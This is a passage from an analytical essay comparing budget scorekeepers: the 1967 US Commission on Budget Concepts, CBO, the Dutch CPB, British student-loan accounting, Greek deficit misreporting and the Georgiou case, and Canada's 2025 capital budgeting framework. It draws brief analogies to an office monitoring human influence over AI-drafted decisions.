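The budgets also differed on timing. If the navy ordered a warship that took years to build, the national income accounts recorded its cost when the shipyard delivered it. The other two budgets recorded payments during construction, the administrative budget when the government issued each cheque and the cash budget when the cheque cleared. Scherer (1967), in *The Report of the President's Commission on Budget Concepts*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, objected that the delivery rule recorded the spending only after the shipyard had finished the work and people had earned their incomes from it.

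| | Administrative | Consolidated cash | National income accounts | 1967 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust funds | Excluded | Included | Included | Included |
| Loans | Included | Included | Excluded | Included, with a separate subtotal |
| When spending counts | Cheque issued | Cheque cashed | Often on delivery | When the government incurs the liability |
| Fiscal 1965, $ billion | Deficit of 3.4 | Deficit of 2.7 | Surplus of 2.3 | Deficit of 1.9 |
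| Fiscal 1968 (estimate), $ billion | Deficit of 8.1 | Deficit of 4.3 | Deficit of 2.1 | Deficit of 10.3 |

In fiscal 1965 and 1966, whether the government had a deficit depended on which of the three existing totals was used. For 1966, the national income accounts showed a surplus of $0.3 billion, while the other two totals showed deficits of $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion. Senators could therefore quote official figures either to praise the government for a surplus or to attack it for a deficit.

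The three totals served different purposes, so their users couldn't have settled on one by finding errors in the other two. The president's economic advisers used the national income accounts to judge how the budget affected the economy. The congressional committees that approve spending mostly used the administrative budget, when they looked at totals at all. The cash budget best showed how much the Treasury would have to borrow.

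### Sixteen people and one budget

In March 1967 Johnson appointed the President's Commission on Budget Concepts (1967) to review how the government presented its budget. Many of its 16 members would have to use the result themselves. They included Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler, Budget Director Charles Schultze and Comptroller General Elmer Staats, the head of the congressional audit office. The chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees and the senior member of the opposing party on each also served. The others included bankers, professors, an accountant, a *Business Week* editor and a former Treasury secretary. The chairman was David Kennedy, a Chicago banker.

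The Commission worked for about six months and reported in October. It did not try to judge whether any tax or spending programme was desirable. Its main recommendation was a single "unified budget" that would cover trust funds and loans as well as ordinary spending. The government would keep publishing other tabulations, including the national income accounts, but officials would stop calling them budgets. The words "surplus or deficit", used without qualification, would refer only to the unified total.

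The agreement was easier to reach because it was about a name. The Commission accepted that no summary could serve every purpose, so economists could keep the national income accounts and the Treasury could keep its cash records, as long as they stopped presenting them as rival deficits. The Commission hoped that people would use the new total long enough for "the budget" to have one clear meaning.

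The Commission accommodated different users by separating loans from other spending. Under its definition, the government would spend $5.9 billion more than it received in fiscal 1968, excluding loans. It would also lend $4.4 billion more than borrowers repaid, bringing the total deficit to $10.3 billion. An economist who thought that loans affected the economy differently from other spending could use the $5.9 billion figure. But the Commission wanted people to call that figure the "expenditure account" deficit, so that nobody would mistake it for the total deficit.

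The Commission also had to decide which organisations belonged in the budget. It asked who owned an agency, who supplied its capital, who chose its managers and whether Congress and the president controlled its programmes. No single answer was decisive, whereas under ESA 2010 any one of three powers is enough to establish control. The Commission leaned towards including borderline cases, but it left out the Federal Reserve banks, the local government of the District of Columbia and two groups of banks that the government had set up but private owners had since taken over.

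### The dissent over loan certificates

The members disagreed openly on one point, the treatment of participation certificates. Federal agencies had been selling investors these certificates, which were shares in pools of loans the agencies had made. Investors received interest, while the government went on collecting the loan payments and bore the losses if borrowers defaulted. The administrative and cash budgets counted the proceeds as a reduction in spending, so an agency could lower the reported deficit by selling certificates. The certificates were worth $1.3 billion in June 1965, and the Commission expected their value to reach $11.1 billion by June 1968.

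Most members thought the government was borrowing against its loans and hadn't really sold them. They wanted the budget to show the certificates as a way of financing the deficit. Fowler, Schultze and Robert Turner, an economics professor and former Budget Bureau official, dissented. They argued that the government was acting as a go-between for investors and borrowers, much as it did when it guaranteed private loans. They thought the budget should subtract money raised this way from lending, because it didn't draw on taxes or general Treasury borrowing.

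The Commission's figure for the 1968 deficit was $6.0 billion larger than the cash budget's. According to the Commission's reconciliation, the certificates accounted for $4.5 billion of the difference, changes in timing for about $1.3 billion, and changes in coverage for about $0.2 billion. Fowler and Schultze had to defend the administration's deficit in public, which gave them an interest in reporting the smaller figure. Even so, both signed the report, with their objection in a footnote.

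### Why the Commission rejected a capital budget

The Commission strongly opposed a separate capital budget, in which spending on buildings and other lasting assets wouldn't count towards the deficit. Under one, the invented country with the new bridge could report its surplus of 10 instead of its deficit of 20. Supporters of capital budgets compared the government to a business, which doesn't deduct the whole price of a new factory from one year's profit.

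The Commission gave several reasons for rejecting a capital budget. It would understate how much the government was currently taking from the rest of the economy. It would tempt supporters of new programmes to relabel them as investment. And it would favour "brick and mortar" over spending on things such as education and training, whose benefits also come later. These reasons haven't persuaded every government. Canada's has since adopted a form of capital budgeting.

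They were also partly about values. The Commission worried that if leaving out capital spending made the budget look balanced, people would be less willing to pay adequate taxes. That concern rests on a view of how much the government ought to tax. The Commission still reached a working definition, which is fairly weak evidence against premise 4, the claim that disagreement about values rules out a standard. The evidence is weak because the members agreed on what a budget should do. They all wanted one that would help Congress choose among programmes, help steady the economy, and be clear to the public. People who disagree about human influence may not agree even on what a measure of it is for.

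### What Washington adopted and what it left out

Most of the recommendations needed no legislation because the president could change the form of his own budget. Within about three months, Johnson approved the report for use in the fiscal 1969 budget, according to a speech to accountants also titled *Report of the President's Commission on Budget Concepts*.

The federal government never adopted the Commission's proposal to move the whole budget to an accrual basis. The Commission wanted most of the change in place for the budget of January 1970. This schedule was ambitious because the Defense Department and some other agencies didn't yet keep accrual accounts, and nobody can know exactly how much income tax people owe until they file their returns. Scherer found the case for accrual convincing but expected the new basis to puzzle the public, since the government might borrow $4 billion while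 reporting a surplus.

The federal budget process still relies mainly on cash measures. CBO's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* describes accrual estimates as more volatile than cash figures, more sensitive to technical assumptions and harder to explain. Loans are an exception, because a 1990 law requires the budget to record the estimated subsidy in a loan when the government makes the loan. The Commission had wanted something similar, with any subsidy counted as spending from the start. The law also covers loan guarantees, which the Commission had left outside the budget.

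So the definition Washington adopted isn't quite the one behind the $10.3 billion figure. Without the timing changes, the Commission's figures give a deficit of about $9.0 billion for fiscal 1968, still more than any of the three old totals. For fiscal 1967, however, they give about $7.4 billion, less than the $9.7 billion in the administrative budget. Because the definition didn't always make Johnson look worse, his acceptance of it doesn't prove his good faith.

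Congress later weakened the unified budget by passing laws that moved some programmes outside it. *Federal Budget Concepts And Procedures Can Be Further Strengthened* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, estimated that these laws understated the fiscal 1981 totals, including the deficit, by as much as $23 billion. The dispute over certificates had also come back, and GAO asked Congress to treat sales of "certificates of beneficial ownership", another kind of claim on government loans, as borrowing instead of asset sales. Yet GAO thought that the framework from 1967 and 1974 was serving the country well, which suggests that a definition can be useful to a scorekeeper for years even while people keep weakening it.

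Social Security is the most important exception in law. Congress has repeatedly removed it from the official budget totals, according to *Background on Budget Concepts*, a staff paper for the private Peterson-Pew Commission on Budget Reform. The deficit that CBO and most newspapers report still includes Social Security.

### CBO came after the definition

The unified budget came into use in the United States in 1968, and Congress created CBO in 1974. This order fits the claim that a scorekeeper needs a shared standard first, but it doesn't by itself show that CBO depended on the unified budget.

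Congress's more immediate reason to act was that President Richard Nixon would sign spending bills and then refuse to spend the money on programmes he opposed. Joyce (2024) describes how this brought a long fight over control of the budget to a head. Congress also wanted its own "informational and analytic arm" (*The Congressional Budget Act of 1974*, a 1975 history by the Congressional Research Service), which a common definition of the deficit couldn't have supplied.

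If Congress had created CBO in 1964 instead, the office could have published all three totals every year and explained the differences. The Commission's report did something very similar, with a table comparing four definitions for every fiscal year from 1957 to 1968. Legislators would have learned a lot from CBO's comparisons, but they could still have argued over whether the country had a deficit in 1965. The cost of a bill would have been just as unclear. A bill to lend farmers $1 billion would have added $1 billion to spending in the cash budget and nothing in the national income accounts. An early CBO would probably have been useful but less authoritative, which supports only the mildest version of premise 5, that a monitor works worse without a shared standard.

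Such an office could have reconciled the three totals because they were different sums of the same taxes, payments and loans. But three measures of human influence might not be based on the same records. An office could still publish them side by side, but might not be able to explain why one rose while another fell.

The scorekeeper also influenced the standard. After 1974, Congress took a larger part in shaping budget concepts, according to the Peterson-Pew staff, and CBO made some hard classification decisions of its own. During the financial crisis of 2008, the Treasury took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that had been outside the budget. CBO decided to count their operations as federal, while the Bush administration's budget office continued to leave them out. CBO had no agreed rule for these two very large companies, but it still had one for most of what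 it counted.

### The Dutch bureau that came before the SNA

The Dutch government founded its Central Planning Bureau (CPB) in 1945, with the economist Jan Tinbergen as its first director. The first international standard for national accounts, the SNA, came eight years later. An international standard is therefore not a precondition in the sense that it must exist before a body like the CPB can start work.

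But the CPB had some definitions to start from. In 1941 the Dutch economist Ed van Cleeff published a set of linked accounts of the Dutch economy for 1938, which he called "national bookkeeping". Statisticians at the country's statistical office developed the method during the 1940s, and one of them, J.B.D. Derksen, described it for English readers in 1946. The CPB drew on these accounts in its early work, so it had written definitions and a separate office to compile the figures. But the method was only a few years old, and other countries hadn't agreed to it.

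The early CPB also had a different job from a modern fiscal council. It belonged to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and its main task was to forecast the economy and prepare an economic plan for the government. It began to cost Dutch parties' election promises only in 1986, more than 30 years after the first SNA. Planners can work with a provisional definition as long as their colleagues understand it, because elections don't depend on the result. Such a definition is harder to use for a body that tells voters whether a minister has kept a promise. The Dutch case suggests that an office monitoring human influence could begin with a provisional domestic standard if it started by describing trends. It doesn't show whether the office could use that standard to judge a government.

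## When the agreed rules mislead or are not followed

In the American and Dutch cases, scorekeepers worked with a new standard or before one existed. Britain and Greece, by contrast, already had the EU's detailed accounting rules. In Britain, statisticians followed the rules when accounting for student loans and still published a misleading deficit. In Greece, officials repeatedly broke the rules, and in some years the deficit they reported was less than half the corrected figure. According to premise 2, as amended, fiscal councils owe their authority to a standard that no party can change alone. These two cases test whether such a standard is enough.

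### How student loans stayed out of the British deficit

Most English undergraduates borrow from the government to pay their tuition fees. In 2018–19, graduates repaid 9 per cent of their earnings above £25,000, and the government would cancel whatever they still owed after thirty years. Lending had grown quickly as fees rose from just over £3,000 a year in 2011 to £9,250 and the government abolished maintenance grants for poorer students in 2016. By 2018–19, it was lending £18.1 billion a year across the UK. The OBR expected graduates to repay only 38 per cent of the total principal and interest on the larger loans that full-time English students had taken out since 2012.

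The national accounts treated this lending like any other loan, as a swap of cash for a claim of equal value. Suppose that a government lends students 100 at 6 per cent interest and expects never to recover 60 of it. Under the rule that applied until 2019, the accounts would develop as follows:

1. Paying out the 100 has no effect on the deficit.
2. The first year's interest of 6 counts as revenue and lowers the deficit, although the students have paid nothing yet and many never will.
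3. The unpaid interest joins the balance, so the next year's interest is higher and lowers the deficit further.
4. Thirty years later the government cancels what remains, and only then does the loss count as spending.

A policy that loses money therefore appears to make money for three decades. The first large write-offs of the post-2012 loans would have come in the mid-2040s, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute. Even those might never have reached the deficit if the government had first sold the loans to investors at a price far below their recorded value, because the sale would count as another swap of assets.

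The cost was easier to see in the debt figures. The government had to borrow the cash it lent, so student loans already accounted for almost £120 billion of public debt. Anyone who compared the deficit with the rise in debt could see that something was missing from the deficit, but the government's main target at the time was for the deficit.

The old rule also made some policies look cheaper than others. A grant to a student counted as spending immediately, but a loan didn't, even if the government expected to lose most of it. When ministers raised the earnings threshold for repayments from £21,000 to £25,000, they gave up a good deal of future income with little effect on that year's deficit. The IFS put the cost at around £2 billion a year under the new accounting rule. In an Institute for Government article, *Student loans were an accounting wheeze*, Wheatley counts the loans among the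 tricks British governments have used to flatter their figures. Ministers clearly benefited from the rule, but it is harder to establish whether they chose loans over grants because of it.

### The OBR's case against the official rule

In July 2018 the OBR published a working paper, *Student loans and fiscal illusions*. It defined a "fiscal illusion" as an accounting treatment that doesn't reflect a transaction's true implications for the public finances. It found illusions in the recorded value of the loans, in the way sales affected the deficit, and in the treatment of new lending and interest. It described two of the alternatives it examined as significant improvements that were compatible with the national accounts.

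One alternative was to count all the lending as spending and all the repayments as revenue, because repayments that rise with earnings and stop after thirty years feel much like a tax to students. Statisticians would need only records of cash paid and received. But many graduates do repay, so a significant part of the money is a loan, and this treatment does not reflect that.

The other was a hybrid that split each year's lending into a loan and a grant, as ONS does now, and recorded interest only on the loan part. The OBR considered this economically sound but difficult, because working out the split would require forecasting graduates' earnings decades ahead.

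In October 2018 the OBR estimated what each treatment would do to the deficit in 2023–24, compared with a country that had no student loans at all:

| Treatment | Counts as spending | Counts as revenue | Effect on the 2023–24 deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rule in 2018 | Almost nothing | All interest charged | £8.2 billion lower |
| All lending as spending | £22.7 billion of lending | £3.3 billion of repayments | £19.5 billion higher |
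| Hybrid | £12.6 billion of lending | £3.7 billion of interest | £8.9 billion higher |

The OBR measured the illusion as the gap between the figures under the official rule and those under the hybrid. The gap was £12.3 billion in 2018–19 and £17.1 billion in 2023–24.

The OBR nevertheless kept using the official rule in its central forecast. Philip Hammond, the chancellor, had promised to keep the deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, below 2% of national income in 2020–21. On the official figures, he was on course to meet that target with about £15 billion to spare. In the same October document, the OBR pointed out that the illusion would be worth £14.4 billion that year, almost his entire margin. It didn't declare the target missed, and it promised to change its method only after discussions with the ONS.

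### Splitting each loan in two

Committees in the House of Lords and the House of Commons had also called for a change, and ONS had been discussing the problem with foreign statisticians since the spring. In December 2018 ONS announced that it would adopt a split much like the OBR's hybrid. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 now counts as spending at once and the remaining 40 earns interest of 2.4, so the deficit rises by 57.6 in the first year. Under the old rule it fell by 6.

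The effect on the actual deficit was somewhat smaller than the October figures suggested. When the OBR included the new rule in its March 2019 forecast, the rule added £10.5 billion to the deficit for 2018–19, rising to £13.6 billion for 2023–24. Later that year, the OBR reported a provisional ONS estimate of £10.6 billion for 2018–19.

The accounting change did not affect what students borrowed or repaid. The IFS therefore argued that if Hammond's target had been right, he could raise it by the amount of the change. But the IFS also expected the new rule to influence policy, because replacing loans with grants, or cutting fees, would look less expensive by comparison. The IFS and Wheatley both calculated that the change would reduce Hammond's margin from £15 billion to about £1 billion.

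The new rule also has weaknesses. Most figures for a past year describe things that have already happened, but the deficit now depends partly on what today's students will earn in the 2040s. When a government changes the terms of existing loans, ONS counts the change towards the deficit if it significantly affects what graduates will repay, but not if only the interest rate changes and most borrowers repay the same amounts as before. The OBR welcomed the new rule as a material improvement but warned that ministers might try to design policies that fell just on whichever side of this line suited them.

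The episode mostly supports premise 2, because it shows that a standard can be wrong in an important way and still keep the scorekeeper and the government from choosing the definition. Hammond could have loosened his target after the ruling, but he couldn't have ordered the ONS to keep the old rule. The OBR could criticise the rule so openly partly because it kept applying the rule.

As a result, bodies with a reputation for independence published an official deficit that looked better than it should have for several years. An office that monitored human influence could have the same problem if it counted a decision as human whenever a responsible person had signed it. Officials could start approving AI-drafted decisions by the hundred without breaking a rule or changing the office's figures. The OBR could estimate the size of the illusion because the amounts lent and repaid were on record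 and it could forecast the rest. The monitoring office would need a second source of evidence, such as how long officials spent on each decision or how often they changed the AI's draft, to find out that its main measure had stopped working.

### The Greek revisions

In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit for 2003 of 1.7% of GDP, comfortably below the EU's 3% reference value. That spring a new government took office and ordered an audit of the public finances. By September the figure was 4.6%. Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) breaks down the change, in percentage points of GDP:

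| What changed in the 2003 figures | Addition to the deficit |
|---|---|
| Lower tax revenue, mainly from VAT | 0.9 |
| Military spending missing from the earlier figures | 0.7 |
| Smaller surplus in the social security funds | 0.6 |
| Payments from the EU | 0.3 |
| Reclassified payments from the Postal Bank | 0.2 |
| Missing interest | 0.1 |

Greece also revised its reported deficits for 2000, 2001 and 2002 upward by more than two percentage points each. Eurostat and the Greek authorities then agreed on new figures for the 1990s, which raised the reported deficit from 2.5% to 4.3% for 1998 and from 1.8% to 3.4% for 1999. Both corrected figures were above 3%, while the original ones had been below it.

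Five years later, soon after another change of government, Greece revised its figures again. In October 2009 it raised its reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP, and its projection for 2009 from 3.7%, the spring figure, to 12.5%. Later revisions raised the 2009 figure to 13.6% and then, in November 2010, to 15.4%.

The rise from 3.7% to 15.4% doesn't measure how much Greece had concealed. The 3.7% and 12.5% figures were projections made before the year ended, and the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributes the jump between them to the economic crisis and election-year overspending as well as to accounting decisions. The revisions to the 2003 and 2008 figures are better evidence of bad statistics, because those years were over when Greece first reported them.

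### Broken rules and disputed classifications

Some of the corrections involved real questions about classification. In the 1990s the Greek state paid large sums into companies it owned and treated many of these payments as share purchases, which don't affect the deficit. But money that covers a company's losses or pays for a particular project counts as spending. Eurostat accepted that some clarification was needed, because the EU was replacing an older version of its accounting rules at the time. However, it found that EU grants for specific purposes had financed most of the payments, so those payments should have counted as spending under either version.

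Payments into state companies accounted for 0.73 points of the 1.67-point increase in the 1999 deficit. Eurostat and Greece also had to settle whether general government included a state-owned company called DEKA, and whether government debt included bonds that investors could exchange for shares. In 2002 Eurostat had insisted on including both. Eurostat conceded in its 2004 report that the accounting rules don't resolve every case, and competent statisticians can disagree in good faith about such cases.

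Other corrections had little to do with definitions. Eurostat wanted Greece to record military equipment on delivery, the same timing rule that kept an unfinished American warship out of one of the three budgets of the 1960s. The Greek authorities said they had no data on deliveries. They used cash payments instead, but their earlier reports had left out some of those payments, which is an error under any timing rule. Military spending accounted for about 90 per cent of the correction to the 2000 deficit and 75 per cent of the correction for 2002.

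The clearest breach came later, after the Greek government closed some off-budget accounts in 2008, moved the remaining €300 million into the budget and counted it as revenue. Moving money between its own accounts doesn't make a government richer, so the statistics office should have removed the €300 million from its figures. According to the European Commission's *Annex 1* (2010), officials at Greece's General Accounting Office had the information by April 2009, but their superiors apparently never passed it on to the statisticians.

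Greek officials could also break the rules in ways that increased the deficit. One of the changes in October 2009 added €710 million to the 2008 deficit for a transfer to a social security fund. Eurostat objected that the transfer should have counted as spending in any case, and that a new government couldn't decide afterwards how to record it. The statistics office and the General Accounting Office then sent conflicting explanations. A new government has an interest in showing a large deficit for its predecessor's last year, so an upward revision may not be honest.

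In some cases nobody knew enough to apply the rules. The Greek treasury held money in hundreds or thousands of separate accounts, and in 2008 the General Accounting Office couldn't be sure what all of them contained. Eurostat suggested counting half the amounts towards the deficit and leaving out the other half until somebody had checked. This was a sensible way to limit later revisions, but it made part of an official deficit figure a guess.

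The classification questions were the smaller part of the problem, at least for 2000 to 2003. Missing military spending, inflated social security surpluses and overestimated taxes explained almost 90 per cent of the revisions for those years. Not all of these errors were deliberate, since tax estimates often change for innocent reasons.

### Why the rules did not enforce themselves

In its 2010 report, the Commission blames both poor statistical methods and poor governance. The Greek statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry, and responsibilities were so unclear that nobody was accountable for any particular number. Officials sometimes passed figures by telephone, with no written record. The Commission concluded that this left the statistics open to political pressure and the electoral cycle.

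Eurostat had watched Greece more closely than any other country. Between the 2004 scandal and the 2010 report, it made ten visits to check the figures and published them with reservations five times. But it had no power to audit. It could check whether Greece had applied the rules correctly to the data it submitted, though it had little means of finding out whether the data were true. According to the 2010 report, this was because the system assumed that national authorities would cooperate in good faith, and "deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation". The Commission described Eurostat's powers over data quality outside the statistical offices as "almost nil".

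EU governments had responded to the 2004 scandal mainly with softer measures, including a self-regulatory code of practice for statisticians and an advisory board to monitor how well they followed it. The board started work in March 2009, a few months before the next Greek revision.

After that revision, in July 2010, ministers gave Eurostat the right to inspect the accounts of public bodies at every level of government, including the detailed records behind them, when it finds significant risks or problems with a country's data. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for euro area countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt, on purpose or through serious negligence. In 2015 ministers used this law to fine Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending.

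Greece therefore shows that premise 2 is incomplete. The Greek government couldn't change the EU's definition of the deficit on its own, but for years this did little to constrain it because it could influence the figures used to calculate the deficit. A fiscal council that scored Greece by the reported figures would have been wrong even though it was following an excellent standard. Its authority would have depended on an independent compiler and on records that outsiders could check as much as on the definition.

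The standard's fixed definitions were still useful once people started checking, because they let Eurostat go through the 2003 deficit item by item and show where the extra 2.9 points came from. Without an agreed definition, an office monitoring human influence couldn't easily tell whether a ministry that left AI-made decisions out of its reports had omitted them or just defined them differently.

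### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In March 2010 the Greek parliament passed a law to create an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT. Its first president, Andreas Georgiou, came from the IMF and started work that August. One of his first tasks, according to the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021), was to oversee the revision of the figures for 2006 to 2009, which Eurostat had been unable to validate. In November he sent Eurostat the new figure of 15.4% for 2009 without first asking ELSTAT's seven-member board to approve it.

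Greek prosecutors pursued him over two matters. One was whether he had inflated the deficit. According to Greek Reporter, Zoi Georganta, an academic and former member of the ELSTAT board, claimed that he and Eurostat had misrepresented the figures to make decisions about the Greek bailout easier. The accusation found supporters on both the left and the right. A smaller real deficit would have weakened the case for harsh spending cuts, which were causing many Greeks serious hardship.

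The evidence for this accusation was poor. The Economist's *The hounding of Greece’s former statistics chief is disturbing* points out that Georgiou arrived after the first bailout and raised the 2009 deficit figure only from 13.6% to 15.4%. His figure couldn't have caused that bailout, though it might have affected later negotiations. Eurostat verified both his numbers and his method, and Greece's government and creditors continued to accept the method. According to Greek Reporter, a panel of appeal judges cleared him three times of inflating the deficit, with the supreme court reversing the first two decisions.

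In August 2016 Marianne Thyssen, the European commissioner responsible for statistics, called it "absolutely clear" that Greek data for 2010 to 2015 were fully reliable, unlike the earlier data. EUbusiness' *EU defends Greek deficit statistics* (2016) also reports that the European Commission urged the Greek authorities to challenge the false impression that anyone had manipulated the data. The Commission wasn't neutral, since Eurostat is part of it and Georganta had accused Eurostat of taking part in the deception. But its statement is more credible because it had rejected Greek figures before and because critics could examine the published method themselves.

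Georgiou's opponents had a more serious argument on the other matter, whether he had needed the board's consent. Greek law made ELSTAT responsible for compiling and publishing statistics, and they took "ELSTAT" to mean the whole board. The prosecutor at his 2017 trial accused him of wanting to turn ELSTAT into a "one man's authority", according to Proto Thema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017). A board can be a useful check on a president who makes a mistake or has a motive of his own, and few national statistics have mattered more than this deficit figure.

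Georgiou relied on the European code of practice, which gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. The code does this because, if the board voted on the deficit, a majority could set it at whatever number they preferred. Outside review by Eurostat is a better check than a board vote because Eurostat has to give reasons based on the rules.

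A Greek court acquitted Georgiou of three charges of breach of duty in December 2016. In August 2017 an appeal court convicted him on one of them, for releasing the 2009 figures without the board's consent, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018 without mentioning his request that it ask the EU's Court of Justice what the code meant.

In *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair hearing, because its supreme court had given no reasons for ignoring the request. The European court didn't decide whether Georgiou had read the code correctly. The Greek government challenged the ruling and then withdrew its challenge, according to Amstat News (2023). In a separate case, the Greek supreme court annulled a ruling against him for "simple slander", an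 offence in Greece that covers true statements.

The supreme court then agreed to reopen the breach-of-duty case, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed (ISI, 2025). *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025), an article by one of his supporters, reports that in September 2025 a deputy prosecutor of the court accepted that the judges who convicted Georgiou had misinterpreted the code, and proposed annulling the conviction. The court has since annulled it. *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) reported the annulment in September 2026, almost sixteen years after Georgiou sent the figures to Eurostat.

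By November 2010 Greece had most of the safeguards it had lacked in 2004. The binding definitions were the same, but the statistics office was now legally independent and Eurostat could inspect the underlying records. The resulting deficit figure was probably the most reliable Greece had produced in years, yet it led to a criminal trial of the head of the statistics office. His opponents couldn't easily change the definition of the deficit, so they attacked his motives and his right to publish the figure without a vote. Premise 2 is therefore too optimistic even when the standard, the compiler and the checks are all sound. These safeguards can give other people good reasons to believe an unwelcome figure, but they can't make those who lose by it accept it.

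## When a government chooses its own definition

Greek officials accepted the EU's definition of the deficit but misreported the figures. A government can also get a more flattering number openly, by choosing what the number measures. In 2025, Canada did this with a promise to balance part of its budget, and the US Senate did it with the cost of a tax bill. Britain did something milder with its debt target in 2024. These disputes test premise 1, that a scorekeeper's verdict has authority only if those it judges cannot easily dispute what it is counting.

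### Canada's promise to balance day-to-day spending

In October 2025 the Canadian government announced a Capital Budgeting Framework, which divides federal spending into day-to-day operations and capital investment. The next budget set two fiscal targets, known in Canada as "fiscal anchors": to cover day-to-day spending with revenue by 2028–29, and to keep the deficit falling as a share of GDP. The government dropped its earlier aim of reducing debt as a share of GDP.

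The invented country from earlier shows why the dividing line matters. It has a day-to-day surplus of 10 and, counting its new bridge, an overall deficit of 20. Suppose 15 of its running costs are subsidies to battery makers that have agreed to build factories. If the government relabels those subsidies as capital investment, its day-to-day surplus rises to 25, but its overall deficit is still 20 and it borrows as much as before.

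The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025* (2025) gives the reasons for the framework. Adjusted for inflation, Canadian business investment outside housing was slightly lower in mid-2025 than at the start of 2015, while in the United States it had grown by almost half. Ministers blamed low investment for Canada's weak productivity and wanted a budget that showed how much federal money went into long-lived assets. At an airport, for example, a new warehouse is a capital investment, while cargo handlers' wages are a day-to-day cost.

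President Johnson's commission rejected a capital budget in 1967, partly because it expected people to relabel favoured programmes as investment. But Britain and Singapore both separate investment from other spending, and the Canadian government cited them as examples.

The Canadian definition is much broader than theirs. It covers any federal spending or tax incentive that contributes to capital formation, which means adding to the stock of lasting productive assets, even if a company, a province or an Indigenous community will own the asset. It focuses on measures that require the recipient to invest and that encourage investment in identifiable sectors or projects. A reasonable argument for this breadth is that much of what a federal government does to promote investment involves assets it will never own, and a narrow definition would hide that effort.

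Still, in the government's own comparison with Britain, Singapore and the Canadian provinces, only the new federal framework counts corporate tax credits as capital. Singapore is especially strict, exempting from its balanced-budget rule only government-owned projects that cost at least S$4 billion and should last at least 50 years. It also caps the total at S$90 billion.

### The PBO's narrower count

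Canada's fiscal council, the PBO, recalculated capital investment on lines closer to the SNA. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Budget 2025* (2025), a review of the budget, put it at $217.3 billion over the six years from 2024–25 to 2029–30, about $94 billion or 30 per cent less than the government's figure. Adding up the budget's yearly projections by category, in billions of Canadian dollars, shows where most of the difference lies:

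| Category | Government's six-year total | In the PBO's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers for other bodies' infrastructure and assets | 141.6 | Yes |
| Yearly cost of wear on federal assets | 51.9 | Yes |
| Tax incentives for investment | 47.7 | No |
| Private research and development | 34.3 | No |
| Housing measures | 28.4 | Some |
| Operating subsidies tied to large private investments | 10.4 | No |
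| Savings from a spending review | −2.7 | |
| Total | 311.5 | 217.3 |

The three categories that the PBO left out entirely come to about $92 billion. The PBO objected that the revenue a tax credit costs the government doesn't measure what companies build because of it. Under the PBO's narrower definition, the operating balance would stay in deficit throughout the six years. Whether the government's plan kept its main promise therefore depended on whose definition of "capital" was used.

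Yves Giroux, a former Parliamentary Budget Officer, had criticised the definition before the budget came out, in *Fall Budgets Good; New Capital Investment Definition Bad* (Giroux and Laurin, 2025). He and Laurin pointed out that Canada's accounts already spread the cost of federal buildings and equipment over their useful lives. They also argued that the government's logic would let it abolish corporate income tax for a few years, call the lost $85 billion a year an investment and report a smaller operating deficit. The budget's focus on conditional measures would probably exclude that extreme case, because companies would keep the money whether or not they built anything. Their practical objection, that the federal government could hardly keep an accurate tally of the assets held by every business it had helped to fund, is harder to answer.

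François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, replied that the framework was "an additional lens" and replaced nothing, infonews.ca reported. The government does still publish the overall deficit. But it had made its promise about the operating balance, so voters needed to know what that balance included.

The PBO could produce its own total because the budget listed the main programmes with an amount for each year. An office monitoring human influence would need similarly itemised records. If a ministry reported only that people had made 90 per cent of its important decisions, the office couldn't recalculate the share under a stricter definition of "important".

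The PBO also recommended that an independent expert body decide which spending qualifies as capital. The IMF called for an independent mechanism too, according to Investment Executive (2025). Such a body would have given Canada something like Britain's division of work between the ONS and the OBR.

The government had no plans to create one, according to paNOW's *Budget watchdog calls for more transparency after Liberals shift fiscal anchors* (2025). Jason Jacques, the interim Parliamentary Budget Officer, told MPs that the government had "full discretion" over its anchors but that new performance measures needed a matching level of scrutiny. His office objected that ministers, having chosen the target, also decided what counted towards it.

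### How Ottawa used the framework in 2026

Ottawa was still classifying programmes under its own definition when the PBO published a closer study of the results in September 2026. paNOW's *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent* (2026) describes two federal programmes that encourage farms to invest in technology that cuts greenhouse gas emissions. The government counted one as capital spending but not the other. The PBO found many more programmes that could arguably go in either category and no consistent published rationale for the choices. It did credit the government with explaining how tax incentives and loan guarantees contributed to its anchor.

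Prime Minister Mark Carney had said a week earlier that the operating budget would balance in 2027–28, a year ahead of schedule. The PBO expected it to balance in 2029–30, a year late. The two-year gap could come from different economic forecasts or from different guesses about how officials would classify future programmes, and outsiders can't easily separate the two without a published rule. The PBO expected only a small operating deficit in 2028–29, so reclassifying a modest amount could have been enough to meet the target without changing policy. A spokesperson for Champagne repeated the pledge, credited $60 billion in savings and called the focus on operating spending a stricter guardrail than a debt ratio.

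A month later the PBO changed its forecast. *Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (Giswold, Kpekou Tossou and colleagues, 2026) projected an operating surplus of $6.2 billion in 2028–29, which would meet the anchor on time, but also overall deficits averaging $3.0 billion a year more than the PBO had forecast in June.

Classification may be part of the reason. The largest new measure they listed was a $36 billion "Productivity Mega Deduction." Budget 2025 had classified a similarly named tax break, the Productivity Super-Deduction, as capital investment. If officials treat the new deduction the same way, it adds to the deficit without affecting the operating balance.

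In Budget 2025, the three categories the PBO excluded from its narrower count came to almost $20 billion for 2028–29. If they are still about that large, the projected $6.2 billion surplus exists only under the government's definition.

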